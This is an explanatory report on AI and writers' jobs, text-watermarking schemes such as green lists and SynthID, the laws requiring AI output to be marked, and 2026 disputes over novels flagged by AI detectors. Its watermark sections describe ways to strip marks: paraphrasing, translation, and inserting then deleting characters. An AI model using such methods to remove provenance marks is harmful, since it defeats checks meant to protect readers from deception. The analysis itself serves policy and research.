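Replacement fits the freelance data best. Postings fell most for short, routine writing, which AI can do with little supervision. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in exposed fields were more complex and paid better. Average pay rises whenever the lowest-paid jobs disappear, even if nobody gets a raise. For example, if a platform has ten jobs at $50 and ten at $200, and six of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises from $125 to $157 while the total paid to freelancers falls from $2,500 to $2,200.

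The evidence for higher output is stronger outside writing. *AI and Jobs* found that the number of completed jobs rose in markets where AI mainly made freelancers more productive, and Teutloff and colleagues found growth in some programming categories. They also cite research in which freelancers who used AI won more jobs. But those freelancers may have taken the jobs from others, so the research doesn't show that everyone would gain if everyone used AI.

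The best evidence on editing comes from a small task that Ivanova and colleagues gave to 36 of their writers. Each used a chatbot to draft an advertisement for a local event, usually in a language other than English, and then improved the draft. The final texts averaged 0.84 in similarity to the drafts, where 1 means identical. Fifty-eight percent of the texts needed only minor edits, and a quarter needed major rewriting. The score is based on matching text, so an important correction, such as changing a wrong date, may barely affect it.

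Ivanova and colleagues didn't measure what clients would pay for such editing, and job counts can miss a loss of income. A copywriter who charges $40 an hour and spends five hours on an article earns $200. If the client supplies an AI draft that takes two hours to fix, the copywriter earns $80 and needs two and a half times as many articles to earn the same amount. Screenwriters also feared being paid less to rewrite AI drafts. Under the WGA contract, a screenwriter who gets an AI draft must still receive the minimum for a first draft, but a freelance copywriter has no minimum and can only ask for more or turn the job down.

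## Watermarks and the laws that require AI output to be marked

Detectors such as Pangram judge a text by its style, so they can fail when the style changes. Pangram failed this way on the fine-tuned imitations of famous authors. A watermark's hidden pattern doesn't depend on style, and anyone with the right key can test for it. OpenAI hosted those fine-tuned models, so it could have watermarked their output too.

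Watermarks also seemed to offer a known error rate. A watermark's pattern is random, so in theory anyone can calculate how often a human text would match it by chance. A detector's developers can only measure how often it wrongly flags the human texts they have collected, and the rate may differ for other texts. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this difference as the reason watermarks seemed better suited to serious accusations such as academic misconduct. The paper's tests, described below, show that the calculation often fails in practice.

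### The green-list watermark

The best-known design appeared less than two months after ChatGPT. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hoped it would help against election manipulation, fake news, cheating on assignments and the contamination of training data. It changes the way a model picks each token:

1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
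2. The software converts the previous token into a number and uses it to seed a random number generator. The same token always gives the same seed.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share $\gamma$ of the tokens, such as half.
4. The software adds a bonus, $\delta$, to the score of every green token.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and repeats the process with a new split.

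A word that is green after one word may be red after another, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout a text. The bonus matters most when several words would fit. If "quick" and "fast" are equally likely and only "quick" is green, a bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "quick" by about 7.4, so the model picks it 88 percent of the time. But after "Barack", "Obama" might have a probability of 99.9 percent. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, the model still picks it more than 99 percent of the time. A simpler version that banned red tokens completely would have made the name impossible to write.

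Testing a text doesn't require the language model. Someone who knows the seeding rule recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing about the lists should use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the test computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Chance predicts 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so $z$ is about 4.2. About 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which should give about 3 false positives per 100,000 unmarked texts.

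They tried this on 200-token passages from a small open model. On average, about 160 tokens were green, and the test caught 98.4 percent of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorised. Repetition could also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token each time. Counting each pair of words only once solves this.

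The mark is fairly hard to remove from a long text. If a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, changing 200 of them can create at most 400 red tokens, because each changed token can turn red itself and also changes the split for the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a $z$ of about 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that an editor who knows the lists must change about a quarter of a long text to remove the mark.

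It takes fewer changes to lower the score of a short text. If 160 of 200 tokens are green, someone who knows nothing about the lists would need about 53 scattered changes to bring the score down to 4. Each change lowers the chance of being green from 80 to 50 percent at two positions.

### SynthID-Text

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly worse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked with OpenAI, proposed a way around this in 2022. A language model already uses random numbers to pick words. In Aaronson's method, those numbers come from a secret key and the preceding words. Each candidate word $i$, with probability $p_i$, gets a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest

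$$u_i^{1/p_i}$$

Over many random keys, the model still chooses each word as often as its original probability implies. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers, so the detector adds up $-\log(1-u)$ for the words in the text, where $u$ is each word's number. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. If the model always had two equally good words to choose from, marked text would average 1.5. Over 200 tokens, the total would be about 300 instead of 200, while chance variation is only about 14. If only one word fits, the key can't affect the choice, so the word carries no mark.

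Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text belongs to the same family. It draws several candidate words using the model's normal probabilities and gives each one numbers that depend on the key. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the word with the higher number advances, and the winner goes into the text. According to Nature Asia's summary of the 2024 paper in *Nature*, one mode preserves the quality of the text and another lowers it slightly to make the mark stronger.

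Google tested the quality-preserving mode on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users gave marked and unmarked answers similar shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with no statistically significant difference. People who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. The trial is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark, but Google ran it and published only combined results, and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of writing quality.

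*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports an independent test of the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On computer code, it reduced the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Detection on code was barely better than chance, because code leaves few free choices.

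Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. Claude users can't turn the watermark off, and it applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to Europe.

### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. The company called its method highly accurate, even after some paraphrasing, in an explanation quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*. However, someone could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI was also concerned about scale, because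 even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations when enough texts are checked. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a detector would wrongly flag 100,000 out of a billion human-written texts.

A company that marks its text also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the programming site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. A law that applies to every company reduces this commercial risk.

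On 5 October 2026, OpenAI reversed its decision, citing European law in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Its new watermark, textGrain, combines random green lists with Aaronson's method. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), this design makes the model's answers less repetitive but the watermark harder to detect. OpenAI planned to add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union within weeks. Business customers anywhere who use OpenAI's models in their own software can switch it on.

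OpenAI tested its text watermark detector at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17 percent.

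These figures are weak grounds for accusing anyone over a short text. Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 500 carry the mark. The detector would flag 400 of those and 95 unmarked passages, so about one flag in five would be wrong. A longer text contains more evidence, so the university could use a much stricter threshold and still catch most of the marked work.

### When marking became a duty

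In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed at the White House to develop watermarks or similar ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, but not text. The US still has no federal law that requires watermarks, according to CEPA, a think tank, but China, California and the European Union have made marking compulsory for some content.

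| Measure | In effect from | Who must comply | Covers text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Companies that signed | No |
| China's labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | AI services, online platforms and users who post AI content | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January | AI providers with over a million monthly users | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the EU market | Providers of generative AI | Yes |

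China requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. California's law requires large providers to offer a detection tool and to embed information about origin in images, video and audio. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, confirms that the California law came into force in August.

Sources give two dates for the European law because a later regulation gave older systems more time. The law firm Reed Smith says the duty was extended to 2 December. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the extra four months were only for systems already on the EU market before 2 August. New systems had to comply immediately. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

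Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can read. The method must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted by United Nations University, which gives companies some room to defend weak marks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June that explains how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by August. Signatories can use watermarking as one method, and they commit to providing a way to detect their marks. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* adds that the code applies to texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and that providers must forbid users from removing the marks.

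A separate part of Article 50 applies to those who publish AI content. They must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The text doesn't need a label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can therefore publish an AI-written article about an election without a label. Most novels and film scripts don't inform the public about such matters, so their publishers probably have no duty to label them.

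### The harms lawmakers had in mind

These laws are mainly about deception. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes the European code as a response to the risk that AI content could deceive people or weaken trust in public information. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, gives disinformation as an example of what the AI Act's marking rules should reduce. The White House spoke of fraud and deception in 2023. None of these three sources mentioned creative workers' jobs. Copyright owners took part in drafting the European code, but they may be publishers or studios that use AI themselves.

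Marking does little for a writer whose employer openly switches to AI. It might help a screenwriter who suspects that a studio has passed off an AI draft as human work, which the writers' contract forbids. But the draft would need to come from a model that marks its text, and the writer would need access to a detector that can read that mark. ChatGPT text in the United States carries no mark by default, so the European law changes little for many American screenwriters.

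### False positives

A watermark's key is the secret that determines all its random choices. Dao and colleagues point out that many guarantees about false positives hold only on average over all possible keys, while a company normally chooses one key and uses it for everything. Suppose 90 percent of keys never flag human texts and the rest flag 10 percent of them. The average false positive rate is 1 percent, but a company that chose one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

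Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. With textGrain, the average false-positive rate stayed near the advertised 1 percent, but some keys went well above it. SynthID's detector sets its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, so it can fail on text unlike that sample. On Python code, every SynthID key exceeded the target rate. In the worst cases across text and image watermarks, the actual false-positive rate was above 40 percent. The researchers had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report and infer which version of SynthID is in use, so the companies' actual detectors may perform differently.

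There is a simple remedy for watermarks whose guarantee holds on average, which is to require much stronger evidence. Suppose the goal is a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. The detector flags a text only if the calculated chance of a match that strong is below

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025$$

The average false-positive rate over all keys is then at most 0.0025 percent. No more than 0.5 percent of keys can have a rate above 0.5 percent, because otherwise the average would be higher. The risk of getting one of those keys plus the risk of a false flag with any other key is therefore at most 1 percent. For the green-list test, this requires a threshold of about 4.06, so the original threshold of 4 was nearly strict enough. A stricter threshold makes the detector miss more marked text. The remedy doesn't work for SynthID's calibrated detector, and Dao and colleagues recommend against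 using detectors of that kind where a false accusation would do serious harm.

### Unmarked models, short texts and editing

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the watermarking software. Muse-Glimmer, whose rewrites Pangram mostly missed, is an open model. One solution is to put the mark into the model itself. GaussMark, which Dao and colleagues also tested, adds a little random noise to some of the model's parameters and later checks a text for traces of that noise. Open models are also less of a problem because many people who misuse AI take the easiest route. The people who flooded *Clarkesworld* wanted quick money, and most such users will probably stay with a familiar chatbot even if it marks its text.

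Each company also has its own key, so Claude's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. A publisher would need to check a manuscript with every company's detector. Ten independent detectors with a false-positive rate of 1 percent each would together flag nearly 10 percent of human-written manuscripts. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore includes, among its five requirements for marking text, a common approach to detection that works for every provider.

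Short texts are a larger gap, given what lawmakers wanted to prevent. The European code doesn't cover most fake reviews, tweets and comments because they are usually under 150 words, although much of the propaganda described earlier took this form. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts, and that the 200-token limit followed discussions with major providers, according to Uuk. If a provider marked short texts anyway, an investigator could combine the evidence from many posts by one suspicious account.

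A person can remove the mark from AI text by rewriting enough of it, as OpenAI's 17 percent figure shows. Human-written text can also acquire a mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person wrote and Claude only cleaned up or translated. Anthropic replies that the mark applies only to words Claude chooses, so correcting a few commas may leave too little to detect. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. A novelist who wrote a book in Polish and translated it with Claude would get the same detection result as someone who had Claude invent the story.

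### Who can check the mark

Some of Claude's users feared that the watermark secretly identified them. Anthropic denies this, and the published SynthID method stores nothing about the user. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matches. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this. They want independent auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys, and they want companies to release matching watermarked and unwatermarked answers so that others can check claims about quality.

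Ball objects that most people who read AI text can't check it. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, because it may miss marks or give false positives. Anthropic promised in August to open its detector to the public but was still working out the details. Even a public detector would find no mark in a novel that someone wrote with ChatGPT or Claude in 2025, before either marked its text. A publisher with doubts about such a book has to rely on the author's word, a record of how the author wrote it, or a detector that judges style.

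## Novels withdrawn in 2026 after detectors flagged them

Publishers usually have no watermark to check when they suspect a manuscript was written with AI, so in 2026 the book trade turned to detectors that analyze style. Publishers and agents dropped several novels that year over suspected AI use. All the novelists denied writing their books with AI, and no public proof has emerged either way. Detectors might protect human novelists from machine-written competition, but a false positive can end a novelist's career.

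### Shy Girl

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor treats her as his pet. It became a minor hit on TikTok. Hachette bought the rights, published the book in Britain that November, and planned an American edition for spring 2026 under its Orbit imprint.

Readers suspected AI use before the publisher acted. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor wrote that the prose looked like a language model's. A nearly three-hour YouTube video made the same argument and got more than 1.2 million views. According to Landymore's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*, Max Spero, who runs the company behind Pangram, tested the book and reported that 78 percent of it was AI-generated. James Taranto wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that a blogger later found the test had used a copy from a piracy website.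 The score may therefore not apply exactly to the text Hachette sold.

On 19 March, shortly after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use, Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl* and stopped selling the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. Hachette said Orbit had decided to cancel before the newspaper's article appeared, according to Somers (2026) in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, but it is unclear whether Orbit decided before the newspaper called. The *Times* thought this was the first time a major publisher had pulled a commercial novel over evidence of AI use, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

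Ballard says she didn't use AI, but that someone who edited the self-published version did. She told the *Times* that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do". Landymore describes the person who used AI as an editor Ballard had hired, while Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes a friend who used it without telling her. Ballard said she couldn't give details because she was pursuing legal action.

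Ballard's account and Pangram's score could both be right, because a detector can't identify who used the model. But if the 78 percent figure is accurate, the editor must have rewritten most of the novel, and someone would have to explain how the author missed that. If the score is wrong, the novel may contain much less AI-generated text.

Hachette said its American and British imprints had investigated for weeks. According to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, the public still doesn't know what evidence the *Times* brought, what the review consisted of, or whether Ballard had a chance to respond. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can tell how much the decision depended on a detector.

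Some in the trade blamed the publisher, Hachette. The consultant Thad McIllroy found it hard to believe that nobody there had seen the online arguments, since publishers buy self-published books largely because of online attention. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect a publisher's market position rather than pure principle. She noted that Hachette became concerned only after readers and reviewers had objected. *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), an article from the University of Liverpool, predicts that the scandal will taint Ballard and the book whatever the truth is.

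### Wild Horse Country

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost an agent and several foreign deals before her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, reached bookshops. The novel is a love story about an Englishwoman who inherits a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. In November 2026 her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates in London, was offering it to publishers in several countries.

O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and Mertens said she had used none. The agency's contract forbids clients to use AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel through two detectors, from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both classified them as human-written.

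Then a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram and got what O'Keefe called "a very concerning result". Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, says the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House. According to O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted on Substack from an entertainment newsletter, O'Keefe heard of the concerns at nine that morning. Mertens showed her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, and said she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools but no language model to write her prose.

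O'Keefe dropped Mertens anyway, "out of an abundance of caution", suspended the deals under negotiation and said she would undo those already agreed. The deals reportedly included a two-book contract with the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). Mertens was taking legal advice. In a statement covered by The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she said her drafts, handwritten notes and research showed she had written the book herself.

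O'Keefe's letter says that Pangram's results contradict Mertens's account and that there is now "a significant question-mark" over the novel, but it doesn't accuse her of lying. It gives no score and doesn't identify the flagged passages, so other people in the trade can't judge how strong the evidence is. Even so, the doubt was enough to deter publishers deciding whether to buy a first novel.

### Other disputed books

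Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a Texas university, lost a larger deal in July. Minotaur, part of Macmillan, had won a fourteen-way auction for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, his first crime novel, and one more book. Reports of the price range from $2 million to $2.5 million (Illingworth, 2026, *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*). People who had read the manuscript began saying it looked AI-generated, and Falade's agents withdrew it within days.

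The agents told publishers they could no longer "authenticate" how the manuscript had evolved, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). They didn't publicly claim that AI had written the book or cite a detector score. One of them, Marc Gerald, said the agency had vetted the book with Falade and could no longer substantiate what it had been told. The agency indicated that parts of Falade's account had changed.

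Falade says he is "completely innocent" and that no one asked him about the rumours. He also called the accusations racially motivated, according to a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book.

The publisher of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, found its evidence in computer files. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a French literary prize, and then faced allegations that AI had written much of it. Nwafor's *I didn’t use AI to write my novel* (2026) reported his denial in September. In October the book dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, over those allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. According to Entangled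 Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026), Orélien admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece but still denied using AI in the novel.

Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, at first kept selling the book. Orélien then stopped gathering evidence that he had written it unaided. Soon afterwards Boréal ended its relationship with him, because an outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some of his files. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned 2027 edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). A metadata marker can show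 that an author used some software on a file, but not whether they used it to check spelling or to write a chapter.

In May, readers found that the detector Pangram rated Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" as 100 percent AI-generated. The story was one of five winners in a round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the literary magazine *Granta* had published it. The prize's organisers and *Granta* both stood by the story, noting that detectors are imperfect. Critics mocked *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written it. According to Desai and colleagues, Nazir was cleared of misconduct and the story later won the overall prize.

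Simon & Schuster also kept a book that a detector had flagged, H.M. Wolfe's bestselling dystopian romance *Daggermouth*. *The Atlantic* reported that the novel showed signs of AI use, citing the Amazon study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had run it through Pangram. Wolfe denied it. The publisher said it stood behind her and that nobody should draw conclusions about an author's work from tools "shown to produce false positives". Chakrabarty suggested to *To Vima* that the publisher kept the book because it was a commercial success. That may be so, but a publisher that distrusted detectors on principle would have said the same thing.

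### Why publishers need a human author

Publishers have a legal reason to care who wrote a book, whatever readers think of AI, because American copyright protects only what a human created. The Authors Guild says federal courts and the US Copyright Office have consistently refused to protect machine-generated material.

A publisher pays for the exclusive right to sell a text, and that right is worth little if the text has no copyright. Suppose AI generated 60,000 words of an 80,000-word thriller. If a rival copied those 60,000 words, the publisher could sue only over how the author had selected and arranged them, and perhaps not even over that. Its clear claim would be to the 20,000 words the author wrote. A film studio or foreign publisher that bought rights in the book would have the same problem.

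Publishers pass this risk to authors through the standard publishing contract, in which the author promises that the text is original. "Original" has its copyright meaning here, so the author is also promising that a human wrote it. If a book contains more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI text, the publisher may be able to end the contract. The Guild thinks that using an entirely AI-generated plot, or adopting AI-generated characters wholesale, could also break the promise.

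The promise concerns the text, so it could matter even if Ballard's account is accurate. An author who hires an editor still guarantees the edited manuscript. AI-generated text is no more protected if the editor generated it than if the author did.

Contracts are less clear about how much AI text is too much. The Guild's model clause, quoted by Kill Zone Blog (2026), requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text and limits it to either a "de minimis" (trivial) amount or 5 percent. In an 80,000-word novel, 5 percent is 4,000 words, or roughly a chapter. A detector that judges stretches of about 300 words can't measure the AI-generated share exactly, especially when the author has rewritten some of the AI's sentences.

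Many publishers have avoided setting a limit on AI use. An executive at one of the five largest told To Vima that the company had decided against adding specific AI terms to its contracts because the technology was changing so quickly. According to the same report, some agents refuse anyone who uses AI even for research, while others don't ask. So two authors who used a chatbot in the same way could be treated differently, depending on their agents and publishers.

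### How well detectors judge fiction

Detector accuracy matters more in these cases than in most because a single result can end a contract. Jabarian and Imas found that the best detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, and Epoch AI found the same.

Weaker detectors perform differently. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild tested five products on ten articles from its own website, all from 2022 or earlier. The table shows how much of each article the products rated as AI-written.

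| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score | Articles scored above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 0 of 10 |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

ZeroGPT scored an obituary of the novelist Joan Didion as 66 percent AI. The test shows the risk of picking a detector at random, but ten articles are too few to establish that a product is safe. They were also news items and announcements. Originality.ai did well on these but flagged nearly one in ten fiction passages in Epoch AI's test. Because the Guild tested no AI text, its results don't show how much AI writing each product would miss. Grammarly's clean record here is therefore weak evidence that O'Keefe could rely on it when it cleared *Wild Horse Country*.

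The Guild suggests that detectors may wrongly flag good prose because language models learned from polished human writing, so a writer's very controlled style may resemble theirs. That's plausible, but evidence from the best detectors doesn't support it so far. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's passages, which came from accomplished writers.

Desai and colleagues found that the newest general-purpose models match Pangram, with almost no false positives, which makes *Granta*'s decision to ask Claude look less foolish. Their 36,427 texts included fiction, and they also tested 200 stories published after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent. The researchers think *Granta* was only a few months early, but that doesn't validate the answer it got in May, because models were weaker then.

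The study's texts averaged 751 words, so the study doesn't directly show how detectors handle a whole novel. A longer text should be easier to judge because it contains more evidence. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, checking an 80,000-word novel costs $40, which is negligible next to a large advance. Chance errors might flag one or two of the roughly 270 windows into which the novel is divided, but they couldn't flag the 210 or so needed for a score of 78 percent. A human-written book could get such a score only if something about the author's style repeatedly caused false positives.

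Passing the test doesn't prove that a book is free of AI text either. Pangram missed nearly all the passages by models fine-tuned on famous novelists and many AI rewrites of scientific abstracts. Friedman notes that Pangram prefers false negatives to false positives, and she wonders whether it can keep up with writers who use AI skilfully. A strict publisher that catches careless use of AI could therefore still buy books from writers who use it skilfully.

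### Books that are partly AI

Most of the novelists in these disputes aren't accused of submitting a book generated entirely by AI. A writer may take a plot from a chatbot, or write a chapter and have AI polish it. Desai and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking who came up with a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2 and Pangram 4.1, which judges only prose, answered correctly on a sample of 860 texts.

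| Ideas | Prose | Fable 5.2, prose | Fable 5.2, ideas | Pangram 4.1, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Human | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| Human | AI | 81.2% | 99.3% | Not scored |

Mixed text is hard to classify partly because definitions differ. The last row includes any human text that AI had edited, even when the edits changed only about 2 percent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after the editing passes a certain threshold, so the researchers couldn't score Pangram fairly on this row. A publisher and an author might likewise disagree about whether a chapter lightly edited by AI contains "AI-generated text".

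Correcting commas alone is unlikely to cause a serious flag at Pangram's threshold, and none of the ten lightly edited passages in the NeurIPS trial received one. But many writing programs also suggest new wordings for whole sentences. A writer who accepted hundreds of these suggestions might not consider that using AI, but a detector could reasonably flag the result.

The second row covers a novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence alone. Pangram will nearly always correctly classify the prose as human, but the Guild says that an entirely AI-generated plot could still breach the contract. Fable 5.2 usually spotted such borrowed ideas, while the other leading commercial models in the comparison caught only 30 to 80 percent of them.

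General-purpose models can also explain their verdicts and quote the passages they rely on. An author can answer a specific claim more easily than a percentage, but the explanations can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes classified a text as human on the grounds that it contained a date from before language models existed. When it applied this reasoning to AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy at judging whether AI wrote the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent.

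### Why a good average doesn't settle one case

The linguist Emily Bender has argued that a detector's average accuracy doesn't settle a single case. The difficulty shows up in how much a flag should change someone's mind. If a detector flags a share $t$ of AI texts and a share $f$ of human ones, then

$$\text{odds of AI after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

How much a detector's flag should raise suspicion depends on how often the detector wrongly flags people who write the way the author does, and nobody has measured that rate for a particular first-time novelist. If a detector catches 90 percent of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags an average of 0.1 percent of human ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by 900, which would turn even a mild suspicion into near certainty. But if it wrongly flags 5 percent of texts by people who write like the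 author, the flag multiplies the odds by only 18.

Schmidt asked why Pangram flagged *Wild Horse Country* when two other detectors didn't. The other two may miss more AI text, and the same arithmetic shows how much their results should count. Suppose, with invented figures, that each passes 60 percent of AI texts and 99 percent of human ones. One pass then multiplies the odds of AI by about 0.6, and two independent passes multiply them by about 0.37. Together, the flag and the two passes multiply the odds by about 330 if Pangram's false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, and by about 7 if it is 5 percent for this kind of writer. The two passes count in the author's favour, but the answer depends mostly on how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing in that author's style.

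Publishers could test whether a detector is reacting to an author's style by running it on writing from before ChatGPT, such as the author's old stories, essays or long emails. The NeurIPS chairs used papers from 2022 in a similar way. If the old writing also got high scores, the author's style would probably be the reason. Low scores would weaken that explanation, though the author's style might have changed since then. The public accounts of the *Shy Girl* and *Wild Horse Country* cases don't mention anyone running this test.

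### What drafts can prove

Accused authors usually offer their drafts, and Illingworth advises writers to keep an audit trail before anyone accuses them. He says the two most important steps take twenty minutes. He also says that a detector has classified his newsletter as machine-written and that he uses AI to help produce it.

Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, thinks such records prove little. A writer might give an AI all the notes and drafts of a book that isn't working, then ask it to repair a plot hole, improve the pacing or find a better ending, instead of getting a novel from one prompt as many people imagine. Good notes and drafts make the AI more useful, so a writer who uses AI heavily may have as many of them as one who doesn't.

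She is right about what eleven drafts can't rule out, but they do make it unlikely that the author generated the whole book in an afternoon, because faking eleven plausible stages of a novel would take a lot of work. They are much weaker evidence about the final revision. A reader could check the last few drafts for long passages that appear suddenly in finished form. A detailed edit history would show this better than separate files, although a writer can retype text from another screen.

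Drafts can also count against the author. Friedman writes that Boréal dropped Orélien after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his manuscript, so having those versions may have hurt him. This gives publishers more reason to ask for files, and an author who keeps a complete record risks revealing uses of AI that seemed harmless at the time.

Friedman would rather see editors use Pangram's marked-up report to start a conversation with the author. If the report classified one chapter as human and another as AI, the editor could ask how AI had been involved. That would be fairer than acting on a single percentage, as long as the editor is willing to believe an innocent answer. Friedman says some agents and publishers no longer trust writers' word.

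The courts have not tested any of these decisions either. Friedman sees no sign of lawsuits against agents, publishers or detector companies. She attributes this to the cost of suing and to what authors would have to disclose. An author who sued might have to give the other side years of private drafts, messages and chatbot logs. An innocent author with little money could reasonably decide not to sue.

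### The Authors Guild's advice and its mark

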